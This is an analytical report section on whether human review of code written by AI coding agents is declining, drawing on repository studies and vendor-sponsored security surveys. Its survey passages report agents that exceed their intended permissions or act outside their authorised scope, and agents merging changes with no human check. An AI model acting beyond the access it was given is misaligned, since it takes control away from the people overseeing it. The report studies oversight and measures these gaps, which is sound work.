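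AI reviewers are much more common in popular projects than elsewhere. In the smaller AIDev set, they took part in reviewing about 35 per cent of agents' pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb detected an AI review on only 8.8 per cent of 2.83 million pull requests by agents across GitHub. Their count is a minimum because it includes only reviewers that leave a recognisable signature. The number of requests with a detected AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

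In 84 per cent of the cases they found, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Copilot reviewed nearly all the Copilot pull requests that had an AI review, while other products did almost all the AI reviews of requests from Cursor and Claude Code. These figures don't directly measure shared blind spots, because one product may use different models for writing and reviewing, and different products may use the same model. But the experiments on correlated errors are a reason to worry about shared blind spots, and teams that switch on the reviewer built into their coding agent have the same product writing and reviewing code by default.

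In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared outcomes by type of reviewer for 2,456 pull requests that reviewers had commented on but not formally approved or rejected. Of the 1,176 with only human reviewers, 68.4 per cent were merged. Of the 281 with only AI reviewers, 45.2 per cent were merged and people closed 34.9 per cent without merging them. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people.

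The difference in merge rates is poor evidence about the effect of AI review. The AI reviewers in the sample never approved or rejected anything, so somebody else decided whether to merge each change. A maintainer who has no interest in a change may neither comment on it nor merge it, leaving it with only an AI review. In that case, her lack of interest explains why the change had no human review and wasn't merged, and the AI's comments made no difference.

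They also judged the quality of AI comments on 98 abandoned pull requests. In 60 per cent of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantive problem, such as a crash, a security hole or a design flaw. This suggests a lot of noise, but they didn't rate the comments on merged requests, which could have been just as noisy. A better argument for keeping people involved is that, in a study they cite, developers acted on 60 per cent of human comments but between 0.9 and 19.2 per cent of AI comments, depending on the tool.

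### When no record means no reader

A developer may have read a change even if there is no record of a review. GitHub records a review when somebody submits one or comments on the code, but not when a developer reads the change in her coding tool before the pull request exists. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code normally start work at a developer's request, so she may have already read the result and opened the pull request as a formality. This would explain why half of Codex's ordinary requests closed in little more than a minute.

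In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 64.1 per cent of agents' rejected pull requests were closed without explanation or discussion. Automation may have closed some of these for inactivity, but in many cases a person presumably looked at the change, disliked it and closed the request without giving a reason. People can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

The share of agent code counted as reviewed also depends on how researchers define a review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. It excluded 1,249 of them (11 per cent) because they had no human comments and treated the rest as human-reviewed. Duma and colleagues found recorded human review on only 16 per cent of requests in an overlapping set. The more popular projects may explain part of the gap, but the two studies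 must also be counting different things. A single percentage for "unreviewed" agent code is therefore hard to interpret without the definition it uses.

Still, some of these changes almost certainly went unread. Li and colleagues mention a developer who submitted 164 pull requests written by agents in three days, nearly as many as the 176 they had submitted without agents in three years. Over three eight-hour days, that leaves less than nine minutes for each request, including the time to think of the task and describe it. Reading every change properly at that rate would be difficult, unless most of them were tiny.

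When something goes wrong, it makes little practical difference to an organisation whether a developer read the change in her tool without leaving a record or nobody read it at all. Even if she read it, no second person did, so separation of duties has failed, and the organisation can't prove to an auditor that anyone examined the change. The distinction does matter for research. Treating every unrecorded review as absent would overstate how much human review has already disappeared, which would make the lack of visible harm look more reassuring than it is.

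### Inside companies

Company records can fill some of these gaps, since researchers can see who used which tools and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

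The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools. It controlled for trends that affected everyone by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. The company's output had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. By then about 90 per cent of its pull requests carried an internal label for AI-written work.

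Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, so each request received less attention unless reviewers doubled their hours. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more requests than people were, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals with no comment. Such a rise, while the workload doubled, is what one would expect if more reviewers were approving code without reading it carefully, though a reviewer can also read carefully and leave no comment.

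Human attention per change fell, but the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat in the company's own data, and so did fixes after merging. This is the best field evidence so far for those who, like Monperrus, want to drop mandatory human review of routine changes. The average pull request also became larger, so a steady revert rate per request means fewer reverts per line.

These results call for caution. A steady revert rate on twice as many changes means twice as many reverts, each of which is a mistake that reached the main code. During the period, the models improved and automated review spread, and either change could have hidden harm from weaker human review. He and colleagues also chose a company unusually well suited to AI that didn't limit its developers' use of the tools. They found that the gains were concentrated in newer repositories and barely present in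 old ones, so a bank with thirty-year-old payment code might not get the same result.

Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve them, according to *Who Approved This?*. Meta's RADAR merges some changes that no person has reviewed. RADAR's incident count is low partly because it selects changes that look safe. Meta could get a fairer comparison by having people review a random sample of the changes RADAR would approve and counting the serious problems they find.

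Systems of this kind also depend on predicting which changes need human review. Siddiq and colleagues tried the simpler task of predicting, from the title and description alone, whether maintainers would reject an agent's security-related pull request. Their most accurate model was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for always guessing "merged". RADAR uses far more information. But rejection is also a doubtful sign that a change needed human review, since maintainers reject requests for being duplicates or badly timed as well as for being dangerous.

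The available figure on how common fully unattended merging has become is from BlueFlag Security, which claims that in more than one in five organisations an autonomous agent has already merged code with no human in the loop, as reported in Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities*. The figure appears in the announcement of a new BlueFlag product, which does not give the number of organisations, how BlueFlag chose them or what it counted as a human in the loop. The product flags changes that agents approved and deployments that no person reviewed, so BlueFlag benefits if buyers think these are common.

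Even if the figure is right, it is a poor measure of how much code is involved, because an organisation where an agent once merged a spelling correction counts the same as one where agents merge thousands of changes a month. BlueFlag also claims that 83 per cent of organisations run coding agents that nobody formally approved, and that most of the developer identities agents use have administrator permissions and no monitoring. These claims are consistent with the problem of borrowed credentials, but they come from the same undescribed sample.

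### Whether reverts and smells measure security

Researchers can collect data on reverts, code smells and bug counts automatically from thousands of projects, but these measures are much less useful for finding out whether weaker review lets more security flaws through.

Developers revert a change only after noticing that it caused trouble, so the login edit and the log of customers' card numbers could both remain for months. The kind of bug tracing Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used has the same limitation, because it starts from bugs developers have already found and fixed.

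Kraishan's method of finding reverts adds some error. He looked at later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most and flagged those whose messages described a revert. This misses cases where a developer rewrites bad code without describing the change as a revert. It may also count a revert of someone else's change to the same file.

Searching for smells doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it finds only what a text pattern can match. The eight types of weakness Kraishan searched for would cover two of the four flaws that Braz and colleagues planted in their experiments, the MD5 function and the SQL injection. They would not cover the other two, the password written to a log and the unchecked negative numbers, or the login edit.

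The patterns also flag harmless code. Kraishan says that a match doesn't confirm a weakness, and he had to correct one pattern during development because it had inflated its category's count about 150-fold. The odds ratio of 0.63 is reasonable evidence that agents in early 2025 were less likely than people to write passwords into code, but it doesn't show that their code had fewer logic flaws.

Even if developers eventually notice some security flaws, an increase in flaws is also statistically hard to detect from revert rates. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 merged changes contain a security flaw, and that developers notice and revert a tenth of these within 90 days. Security flaws would then account for 5 of the 115 reverts implied by the rate in Kraishan's human group. If weaker review doubled the number of flaws to 100, it would add only 5 more reverts, raising the rate from 11.5 to 12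 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase would require about 65,000 changes in each group, and Kraishan's human group had about 3,000 merged requests. The study by He and colleagues had enough changes in total to detect a difference of this size in principle, but the tools, the size of the requests and the reviewers all changed at once at their company.

A more direct study would start from confirmed vulnerabilities, trace each to the change that introduced it, and check whether a person had reviewed that change. It would need to follow the code for longer than 90 days, because attackers and researchers may not find a flaw for years. It would also need a record of who actually read the change, which GitHub's review data can't supply. A company could create that record by asking reviewers to note briefly what they checked, and could then audit a random sample of merged changes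 for flaws.

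## What security practitioners say in surveys

Surveys can provide information that repository records can't, such as what a company allows its agents to do and how many security teams have dealt with an agent that went wrong. Many surveys have appeared since late 2025, most of them commissioned by companies that sell security products, and their headline figures seem to conflict. In some, nearly every security team is holding agents back, while in others a growing share of companies let agents take dangerous actions with nobody checking. Much of the conflict comes from mixing up what people fear, what their organisations permit and what has happened to them.

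### What they fear

In surveys, a large majority of security leaders express worry about AI agents. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92 per cent were concerned about the use of agents across the workforce and its effect on security. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* describes a survey by Rubrik, a data-security company, in which 86 per cent of IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that all 250 senior security staff surveyed by Apono, which sells access controls, agreed that an attack on agents' workflows would do more damage than a traditional cyberattack.

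Such uniform answers are little help in comparing organisations, since careful and careless companies give the same reply. They also cover agents of every kind, including those not used in software deployment. The most common worry in the Darktrace survey was exposure of sensitive data (61 per cent), which can happen when an agent leaks a customer list while drafting emails.

In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026*, 78 per cent of 650 chief information security officers (CISOs) were concerned about their own liability for security incidents. The question wasn't limited to incidents involving agents, but a CISO who expects to be blamed may value a record of who approved a change, even if the approver rarely finds a flaw.

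Aikido, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, surveyed 450 security leaders, developers and application-security engineers for *State of AI, Developers, & Security*. It reports that 96 per cent expect AI to write secure, reliable code eventually, but only 21 per cent expect it to do so without human oversight. "Oversight" could mean approving every merge or reading the logs afterwards, so the result doesn't show how many would keep mandatory sign-off.

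### What organisations permit

JumpCloud, which sells software for managing accounts and devices, reports the sharpest change in what organisations let agents do. In its *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?*, 25 per cent of organisations required human review before high-risk actions, down from 40 per cent six months earlier. The share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11 to 26 per cent. Automated review after the action was the most common arrangement, at 44 per cent.

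In *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, an article for JumpCloud's website, Krishna (2026) describes high-risk actions as those that run directly inside critical databases, production environments and communication platforms. Releasing the shop's login edit would fit that description, but merging it might not.

In JumpCloud's *New Study* (2026), a press release, 70 per cent of organisations let AI take high-risk actions without prior human approval, either with full autonomy or with automated review afterwards. This is weaker than the headline's claim that most organisations have abandoned human oversight of AI. The share requiring approval fell by only 15 points, and many of the organisations that don't require it now may never have done so.

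Even those 15 points are uncertain. The earlier figures match JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), a survey of 261 people. Approval before high-risk actions was a requirement at 48 per cent of the organisations still testing agents, 42 per cent of those using them for low-risk work and 29 per cent of those using them for business-critical work. Weighting each figure by the size of its group gives

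0.28 × 48 + 0.41 × 42 + 0.31 × 29 = 39.7 per cent.

The later survey had 800 respondents. If both surveys had used random samples of the same population, the 15-point fall would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

The two surveys sampled different populations, however. JumpCloud calls its trends "directional" because the wording, answer options and sample all changed. The later survey included only organisations that use Google Workspace as their main office software. The share with agents in production was 72 per cent in the earlier survey and a little over 60 per cent in the later one. Companies are unlikely to have been giving up agents during those months, so the surveys probably reached different kinds of company. The interval between the surveys is also approximate, since the report's "six months ago" figure for AI maturity matches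 JumpCloud's *The Dual Disconnect* (2026), whose fieldwork took place in September 2025.

Wording can affect these figures as much as time does. For *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, asked organisations in January 2026 which model of autonomy they used. Of those organisations, 53 per cent let agents work alone on low-risk tasks but had people review riskier actions. Another 24 per cent kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13 per cent described their agents as fully autonomous. By this measure, 77 per cent kept some human review of riskier work, nearly twice JumpCloud's earlier figure of 40 per cent. People may find it easier to endorse a general description of their policy than to confirm that approval is required before every high-risk action.

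In Snyk's *The End of Human-Speed Security*, half of the security leaders surveyed said AI was already acting in their organisation as a "quasi-autonomous agent", taking actions without direct human review. Snyk, which sells tools that check code for security flaws, didn't limit these actions to high-risk ones, so an agent that sorts security alerts could count. It also didn't establish whether the organisation had permitted the actions.

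Snyk compared the answers with usage data from more than 500 customer environments and found agentic frameworks in 20 per cent of organisations. It concedes that some of the reported autonomy is "perceived". The customers and the respondents were different groups, so the gap between 50 and 20 per cent doesn't show how much people exaggerated. Snyk also reports that 27 per cent admitted to a "rubber-stamp" approach, meaning they let software vendors switch on new AI features with minimal internal review. This is a different failure from approving a code change unread.

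Apono's results seem to show the opposite. Of its 250 respondents, 98 per cent said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or narrowed their scope. Some 77 per cent reported a moderate slowdown or extra scrutiny, and 21 per cent reported a significant delay or reduced scope. *Agentic AI Risk Survey* (Avner, 2026), written for Apono, concludes that security leaders are deliberately slowing adoption.

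Both sets of findings can be true because Apono asked about projects and JumpCloud asked about actions. A company might spend three months reviewing a deployment agent, remove its access to customer records, and then let it release software without approval. Its CISO and IT manager could then truthfully report, respectively, that security concerns had slowed the project and that the agent had full autonomy. If both surveys described the same organisations, at least 24 per cent would have had both a slowed project and a fully autonomous agent, since 98 and 26 add up to 124.

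Apono also set a low bar, because one added review step was enough to count. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, asked a stricter question in a survey for Cequence Security, which sells security for software interfaces and agents. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 67.8 per cent of respondents said a security or governance review had directly delayed or stopped a deployment. Only 2.5 per cent had paused deployment over such concerns, while 46 per cent were expanding their use of agents across several departments. Security teams appear to delay many projects that then go ahead.

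### Who approves and who answers

Security staff often don't have the final say in approving agents for production. In the EMA survey, the chief information officer or chief technology officer gave that approval in 54.5 per cent of organisations, while a chief information security officer or chief security officer did so in 15.8 per cent. These figures cover approval of the agent as a whole, so they are weak evidence of who signs off on each change it makes later.

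Responsibility after deployment is less clear. Mitchell describes Apono's finding that accountability for AI-related cyber risk still rests mainly with CISOs and security teams. In JumpCloud's earlier survey, however, only 17 per cent of organisations had a designated security leader accountable for agents' actions, and 47 per cent left that responsibility to IT by default. One question concerned cyber risk and the other agents' actions, but together the findings suggest that a CISO may be blamed for a breach caused by an agent that another executive approved and the IT department runs.

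JumpCloud also found that 55 per cent of organisations had no central way to shut agents down. A manager who has to disable agents one system at a time can stop them only slowly, even if that manager is accountable for them.

### What has happened to them

In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 65 per cent reported at least one incident related to an AI agent in the past year, and 82 per cent had discovered agents they hadn't known about. The second figure covers agents that had already been found, but the Alliance presented it in a headline as the share of enterprises that have unknown agents in their environments. The 41 per cent of respondents who had found such agents more than once do have good reason to suspect that others remain.

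The announcement does not define "incident". Of the respondents, 61 per cent reported data exposure, 43 per cent operational disruption and 35 per cent financial loss. None said there had been no material business impact, which is surprising because security teams normally contain some incidents before they cause damage. Either the respondents counted only harmful cases or the answer options steered them towards reporting harm.

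The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a separate survey for Zenity, another vendor of agent security, which drew 445 responses in September and November 2025. Of those respondents, 47 per cent reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The difference between 47 and 65 per cent doesn't show that incidents rose over the winter. The samples differed, and "agent-related incident" is broader than "security incident", since it could include an ordinary outage.

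In the same survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 53 per cent of respondents said agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8 per cent said "never". Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, calls violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", a figure that appears to include everyone who did not answer "never". The remaining 39 per cent gave some other answer, and organisations where violations are rare or unknown should not be counted as having routine ones.

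TechInformed reports that 65 per cent of respondents to EMA's survey had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access, with 29 per cent reporting measurable impact on the organisation and 36 per cent catching the action before it had any material effect. The highest figure comes from Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026), in which 87 per cent of organisations reported an agent-related security event in the past year. Harness, which sells software-delivery tools, surveyed only large companies that already ran agents at least as a live proof of concept, so they had more opportunities for something to go wrong.

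| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Agents exceed permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | Agent-related incident | 65% |
| EMA, for Cequence | Out-of-scope action, near misses included | 65% |
| EMA, for Cequence | Out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |
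| Harness | Agent-related security event | 87% |

The login edit would not count as an out-of-scope action, because the agent changed a file it was allowed to change in order to do what the ticket asked. It would become an incident only after someone discovered the break-ins and traced them to the agent. An agent that tried to open a forbidden folder and was blocked could count as a near miss, even though the controls had worked. Surveys about scope are therefore better at capturing agents that try to exceed their permissions than agents that stay within them but write insecure code. Aikido's finding that one in five respondents had suffered a serious incident linked to AI-written code is closer to the second problem, but it doesn't separate changes a person had approved from changes nobody had approved.

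The surveys are more informative about how long organisations take to stop an agent, which matters to anyone who relies on monitoring instead of sign-off. In the Zenity survey, 58 per cent said that detecting and responding to an incident takes five hours or longer, which would be ample time to guess passwords through the hole in the login check. In the EMA survey, 32 per cent could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55 per cent could detect one within hours but had to contain it manually.

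### Confidence and who expresses it

In the EMA survey, 92 per cent of respondents were confident that their governance and compliance frameworks could keep pace with agents, although 65 per cent had seen an agent act out of scope. At least 57 per cent must therefore have given both answers. The two can be consistent, because confidence in a framework concerns the future, and a team that caught an agent before it did any harm might reasonably trust its controls more.

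Of the same respondents, 94 per cent were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent gave new agents just the access their task required. So at least 61 per cent were confident of something their own procedures did not ensure. Randolph Barr, Cequence's CISO, thinks such confidence usually arises because people follow an approved process and assume this makes them secure, even when they have no technical means of controlling what the agent does.

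Other surveys found much less confidence. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, fewer than half of more than 300 CISOs and security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata, only 18 per cent of respondents were "highly confident" that their identity systems could manage agents. Wording explains part of the difference, because nearly half of the 94 per cent who expressed confidence in EMA's survey were only "somewhat" confident.

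Harness found that organisations confident in their agents' security were about as likely to have had a security event as the sample as a whole. Of the 75 per cent that considered their agents secure from end to end, 88 per cent had suffered an event in the past year, compared with 87 per cent of all organisations surveyed. While 76 per cent believed they could disable or roll back a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes, only 33 per cent had an instant kill switch in production. Harness adds that most of the others had some slower way to reverse a change.

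Senior people tend to be more optimistic than the staff below them. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners for OpenText, a business-software company. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 65 per cent of top executives but only 35 per cent of staff said their organisation had tools or processes for responding to misuse such as prompt injection. In JumpCloud's earlier survey, 68 per cent of chief information officers believed their agents were fully integrated into formal access policies, compared with 35 per cent of IT managers and team leads.

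A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security-training company, found a similar difference. Half of the leaders reported a formal AI risk programme, against 36 per cent of practitioners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. Only 57 executives took part, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 25 points. But several surveys show the same pattern, and a plausible explanation is that managers know the policy while staff know how people work. If so, the share of organisations that require human review is probably larger than the share where someone examines the action properly.

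Some results from SANS and Ponemon relate only indirectly to oversight. SANS found that 63 per cent of practitioners had seen significant shortcomings when using AI to detect and respond to threats, up from 45 per cent in 2025. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year. These findings are a reason to check an agent's security advice, but they don't measure how well agents review code. In the Ponemon survey, 43 per cent cited a lack of proper risk and security controls as a reason not to adopt agentic AI. Only 38 per cent of respondents worked at organisations that had fully or partly adopted it, so many were judging something they did not yet use.

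### Practitioners for and against manual approval

Few of the people quoted in these surveys defend human approval of every change. Krishna comes fairly close for actions that "deserve a real human decision". Like the Extreme Networks executive, she thinks a system's good record makes people careless about approvals. She adds that they then come to see approvals as a bottleneck and remove them. She wants the amount of oversight to depend on the risk. Krishna is a content marketer with a background in IT engineering, and JumpCloud advertises "human-in-the-loop checkpoints" as part of its product.

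Ofir Stein, Apono's chief technology officer, thinks it unrealistic to expect CISOs to accept broad autonomy before their organisations have mature identity and access controls. Apono, now part of 1Password, sells those controls. His position supports keeping people involved for now, but it also implies that an organisation could relax approval after buying and installing the right product. Avner writes explicitly that autonomy becomes sustainable when agents receive only the access a task requires and lose it automatically afterwards.

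An anonymous respondent to the SANS survey, who had no product to promote, said, "We tend to treat our AI as a digital intern and check its work." Igor Andriushchenko, CISO of Lovable, which sells an AI tool for building apps, says in a remark published by Aikido that people in security worry far more about having too few security staff than about AI replacing them. A company that requires security specialists to approve agents' changes may therefore not have enough of them.

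Snyk disagrees most directly, arguing that organisations must replace manual approvals with automated technical enforcement because attackers already automate 80 to 90 per cent of their campaigns. But attackers' speed is a better argument for fast detection and patching than for merging ordinary features without human review. Snyk also sells the automated checks that would replace the manual ones. ConductorOne, an identity-management vendor, similarly argues that identity governance built around human approval is struggling to keep pace, according to Digital IT News' *ConductorOne Future of Identity Report Released*.

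Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, says that legacy controls don't work for agents and that organisations should continuously limit each agent to its purpose. Kliger wants security teams to watch what agents do while they run. Barr advises starting with an inventory of every agent and comparing what each one does with what its owner intended. Each works for a company that sells help with the task he recommends.

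These proposals can be used alongside human sign-off, and they would make it safer to give up some kinds of approval. Narrow permissions can stop an agent from deleting a database even when the approver is tired. They would not have prevented the flawed login edit, because the agent needed permission to edit that file. Replacing a human reviewer for that kind of flaw would require better automated security review, which access-control products do not provide.

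### What the polls can measure

The table compares the main surveys. SANS sells training, while the other sponsors sell products that organisations might use to manage agents or agent-written code.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Fieldwork or publication | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 IT and security staff | September and November 2025 | Agent security |
| Darktrace | 1,540 security leaders and practitioners | October to November 2025 | Threat detection |
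| Apono | 250 senior security staff | December 2025 | Access control |
| Snyk | 515 security leaders and specialists | December 2025 to January 2026 | Code and AI security |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security staff | January 2026 | Identity security for agents |
| OpenText | 1,878 IT and security staff | Published March 2026 | Business and security software |
| JumpCloud | 800 IT leaders, 1% of them CISOs | Published July 2026 | Identity and device management |
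| Harness | 700 engineering and IT staff | July 2026 | Software delivery |
| Cequence | 202 IT and security decision-makers | Reported August 2026 | Interface and agent security |
| SANS | 536 practitioners and 57 executives | 2026 | Security training |

Survey answers can be accurate even when a vendor sponsors the survey. Token Security and Zenity each paid for a survey and helped write its questions, but the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results. The sponsors' influence is easier to see in the choice of subject. Identity vendors ask about access and inventories, and no sponsor in the table has much reason to ask how many flaws a human reviewer catches. Vendors can also use nearly any answer to help sell their products. Apono and JumpCloud both argue for access controls, Apono because CISOs are cautious and JumpCloud because caution has declined.

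Small samples make the finer percentages unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* notes that the 3.5 per cent who usually learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner were seven organisations. Differing definitions cause larger discrepancies. In the ConductorOne survey, 95 per cent of organisations ran agents that performed IT or security tasks autonomously, whereas Ponemon put adoption at 38 per cent. ConductorOne surveyed large US companies and Ponemon surveyed worldwide, but they almost certainly defined "agent" differently too.

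Very few survey questions are specifically about software deployment. Strike48, for example, found that 84 per cent of 100 security leaders wanted agents to do first-line security monitoring and 22 per cent were ready to automate it fully. Those figures may not apply to deployment, because a leader could let an agent sort alerts and still forbid it to merge code.

Harness asked how organisations decide whether a change is ready for production. Among those that promote agent changes, 30 per cent used an automated gate with a fixed standard, 28 per cent a manual one and 31 per cent case-by-case review, while 11 per cent had no formal process. The question was mainly about changes to agents themselves, such as a new prompt, so the answers can't show how often people approve the changes that agents make to other software.

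Checkmarx's *Just Launched* presents a survey of 2,350 CISOs, application-security managers and developers. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, reports that 75 per cent of organisations knowingly deploy vulnerable code. It also divided organisations by the share of their production code that AI had written. The rate of shipping code with known vulnerabilities rose from 14 per cent in the lowest group to 47 per cent in the highest. (These rates must use a stricter measure than the 75 per cent, since no group comes near it.)

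The pattern is consistent with AI making code less safe, but organisations that adopt AI fastest may also tolerate more risk in general. Somebody knew about these vulnerabilities before release, so they had not escaped detection. Human sign-off protects customers only if the person who sees the flaw is free to refuse, and Checkmarx found that 95 per cent of CISOs had felt pressure to suppress or delay compliance-related security findings.

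Many surveys record whether respondents think risk has increased. In Help Net Security's *AI is rewriting how software is built and secured*, most security leaders said their overall risk had risen since they adopted AI. They may well be right, but AI adoption also changes the amount of code, its authors and the tools that check it, so respondents can't isolate the effect of weaker approval. None of the surveys' headline results compares incident rates at organisations that require approval with rates at those that don't.

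Harness asked a more concrete question, and 58 per cent of organisations reported more production incidents per 100 changes since deploying agents, while 25 per cent reported fewer. Even this rate is hard for respondents to judge without records. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts rose only in proportion to output, but engineers who saw more of them could sincerely have told a pollster that changes were failing more often.

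## How code reviewers judge responsibility for agents' changes

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests that respondents believed AI had largely written. They found that AI authorship alone did not lead reviewers to reject a request. Reviewers wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence of testing and a person who would look after the code once it had merged.

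The researchers found 516 public email addresses for code reviewers in popular AIDev projects, and another 3,357 from 182 other established open-source projects. They also advertised on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses in two months. They excluded 22, nearly all because more than half the questions were blank. If they emailed every address, fewer than 7 per cent of recipients replied, even if no responses came through LinkedIn. Most respondents had relevant experience, as 78 per cent had reviewed at least ten AI-written requests and about half had reviewed more than 40.

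### What reviewers ask for

Respondents rated how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation, first if a person had written it and then if AI had. In every case, they assumed that the automated tests had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
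| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Extra tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for restructuring, where the author claims that the code's behaviour hasn't changed and tests may not reveal a change. For security-sensitive code, almost all reviewers wanted an explanation regardless of who had written it, and 78 per cent gave both versions the same rating.

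These differences probably overstate the effect of authorship. The question about people always came first, and the one about AI emphasized human explanation more, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper limits. The answers also describe what respondents intend to do. In the AIDev projects, half of Codex's security-related pull requests closed within about four minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the caution respondents reported. The survey respondents and the reviewers in those projects are different groups, but people may also be more careful in a questionnaire than at work.

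When respondents chose from a list of conditions for starting a review of an AI-written request, 66.5 per cent picked passing tests and 56.9 per cent a clear description. Fewer wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code (41.8 per cent) or an explicit statement of ownership (32.2 per cent). Only 19.2 per cent applied the same criteria to every author. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a request, given by 64.9 per cent, was a vague, AI-generated description.

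Respondents had raised many of the same concerns in their own words earlier in the questionnaire, before they saw the list that could have suggested them. Of 200 usable answers about how their reviewing had changed, 119 mentioned asking about the reason for a change, which parts AI had written or who would own the change.

Only 12.6 per cent of respondents would close a newcomer's request that looked like unmodified AI output. If they suspected a newcomer had used AI, 55.6 per cent would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. Respondents also gave little weight to reputation. Only 23.4 per cent considered an active GitHub profile highly influential, compared with 82.4 per cent for a professional response to the first round of feedback.

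### Reviewability debt

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the burden on reviewers when a request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unresolved. This burden can be large even when the change is correct.

Suppose a developer in the online shop's marketing team asks an agent to replace the component that calculates delivery dates. The agent opens a 600-line request that fluently describes what changed but doesn't explain why. The code is correct and the tests pass. A reviewer spends two hours working out the purpose of the replacement and checking how it handles public holidays, which the tests don't cover. If the developer had spent 30 minutes explaining the purpose and testing the holidays, the review would have taken 40 minutes. The reviewer's extra 80 minutes are reviewability debt, and the developer and reviewer together have spent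 50 minutes more than they needed to.

The reviewer can make up for the missing explanation and tests by working longer, but she can't give the code an accountable owner unless she takes on the job herself. The developer returns to marketing and considers the code the engineers' responsibility, while the reviewer agreed only to check it. The change was correct when it merged, but a year later the courier changes its holiday schedule and the shop starts promising delivery dates it can't meet. Nobody has agreed to fix the component, and nobody has the authority to decide whether to restore the old one.

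The login edit is almost the reverse. It was two lines long, its reason was in the ticket, its tests passed and a developer on the team could maintain it. A reviewer could confirm that it met all four demands and still approve the flaw that exposed every account. Making a change reviewable makes it easier to examine carefully, but doesn't ensure that anyone looks for the right flaw.

Some respondents proposed rules that would come closer to catching it. Of 171 usable suggestions for team guidelines, a third were to ask for evidence suited to the kind of change, and 15 per cent were to send risky changes to a specialist or another responsible person. One respondent would require the owner of the relevant area to review any AI-written change to login, permissions or secrets. That owner might well ask who can set the phone app's label.

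Nobody has measured how much reviewability debt agents create. The researchers derived the idea from patterns in survey answers and did not time reviews or follow the code after it merged. The survey also over-represents open-source developers with public email addresses, so companies that already assign every change to a team may have less trouble finding an owner.

### What practitioners write in public

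Agarwal and colleagues studied the same subject through what practitioners publish. They collected 31,079 Reddit threads from 43 forums and 7,630 web articles, using searches that paired each view with its opposite. A language model discarded documents that were not about code review. The researchers then randomly sampled 3,100 of the roughly 9,100 remaining documents from 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders labelled the text, one looking for ways AI might erode review, one for ways it might strengthen it, and one taking a neutral view. They produced 4,838 labels, all tied to quotations.

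The theory that the researchers built from these labels has 26 factors, such as review depth and code quality, and 67 links between them. The direction of 64 links is settled. For example, reviewers who distrust AI-written code read it more closely. The other three are contested. Two concern whether automated review improves or harms the quality and security of code. According to one source, the review tool CodeRabbit caught about 82 per cent of planted bugs, while according to another, automated review finds style problems but misses faults that appear only under heavy load. Both could be right, since they concern different bugs. The third is the effect of review policy on delay, which depends on how selective the policy is.

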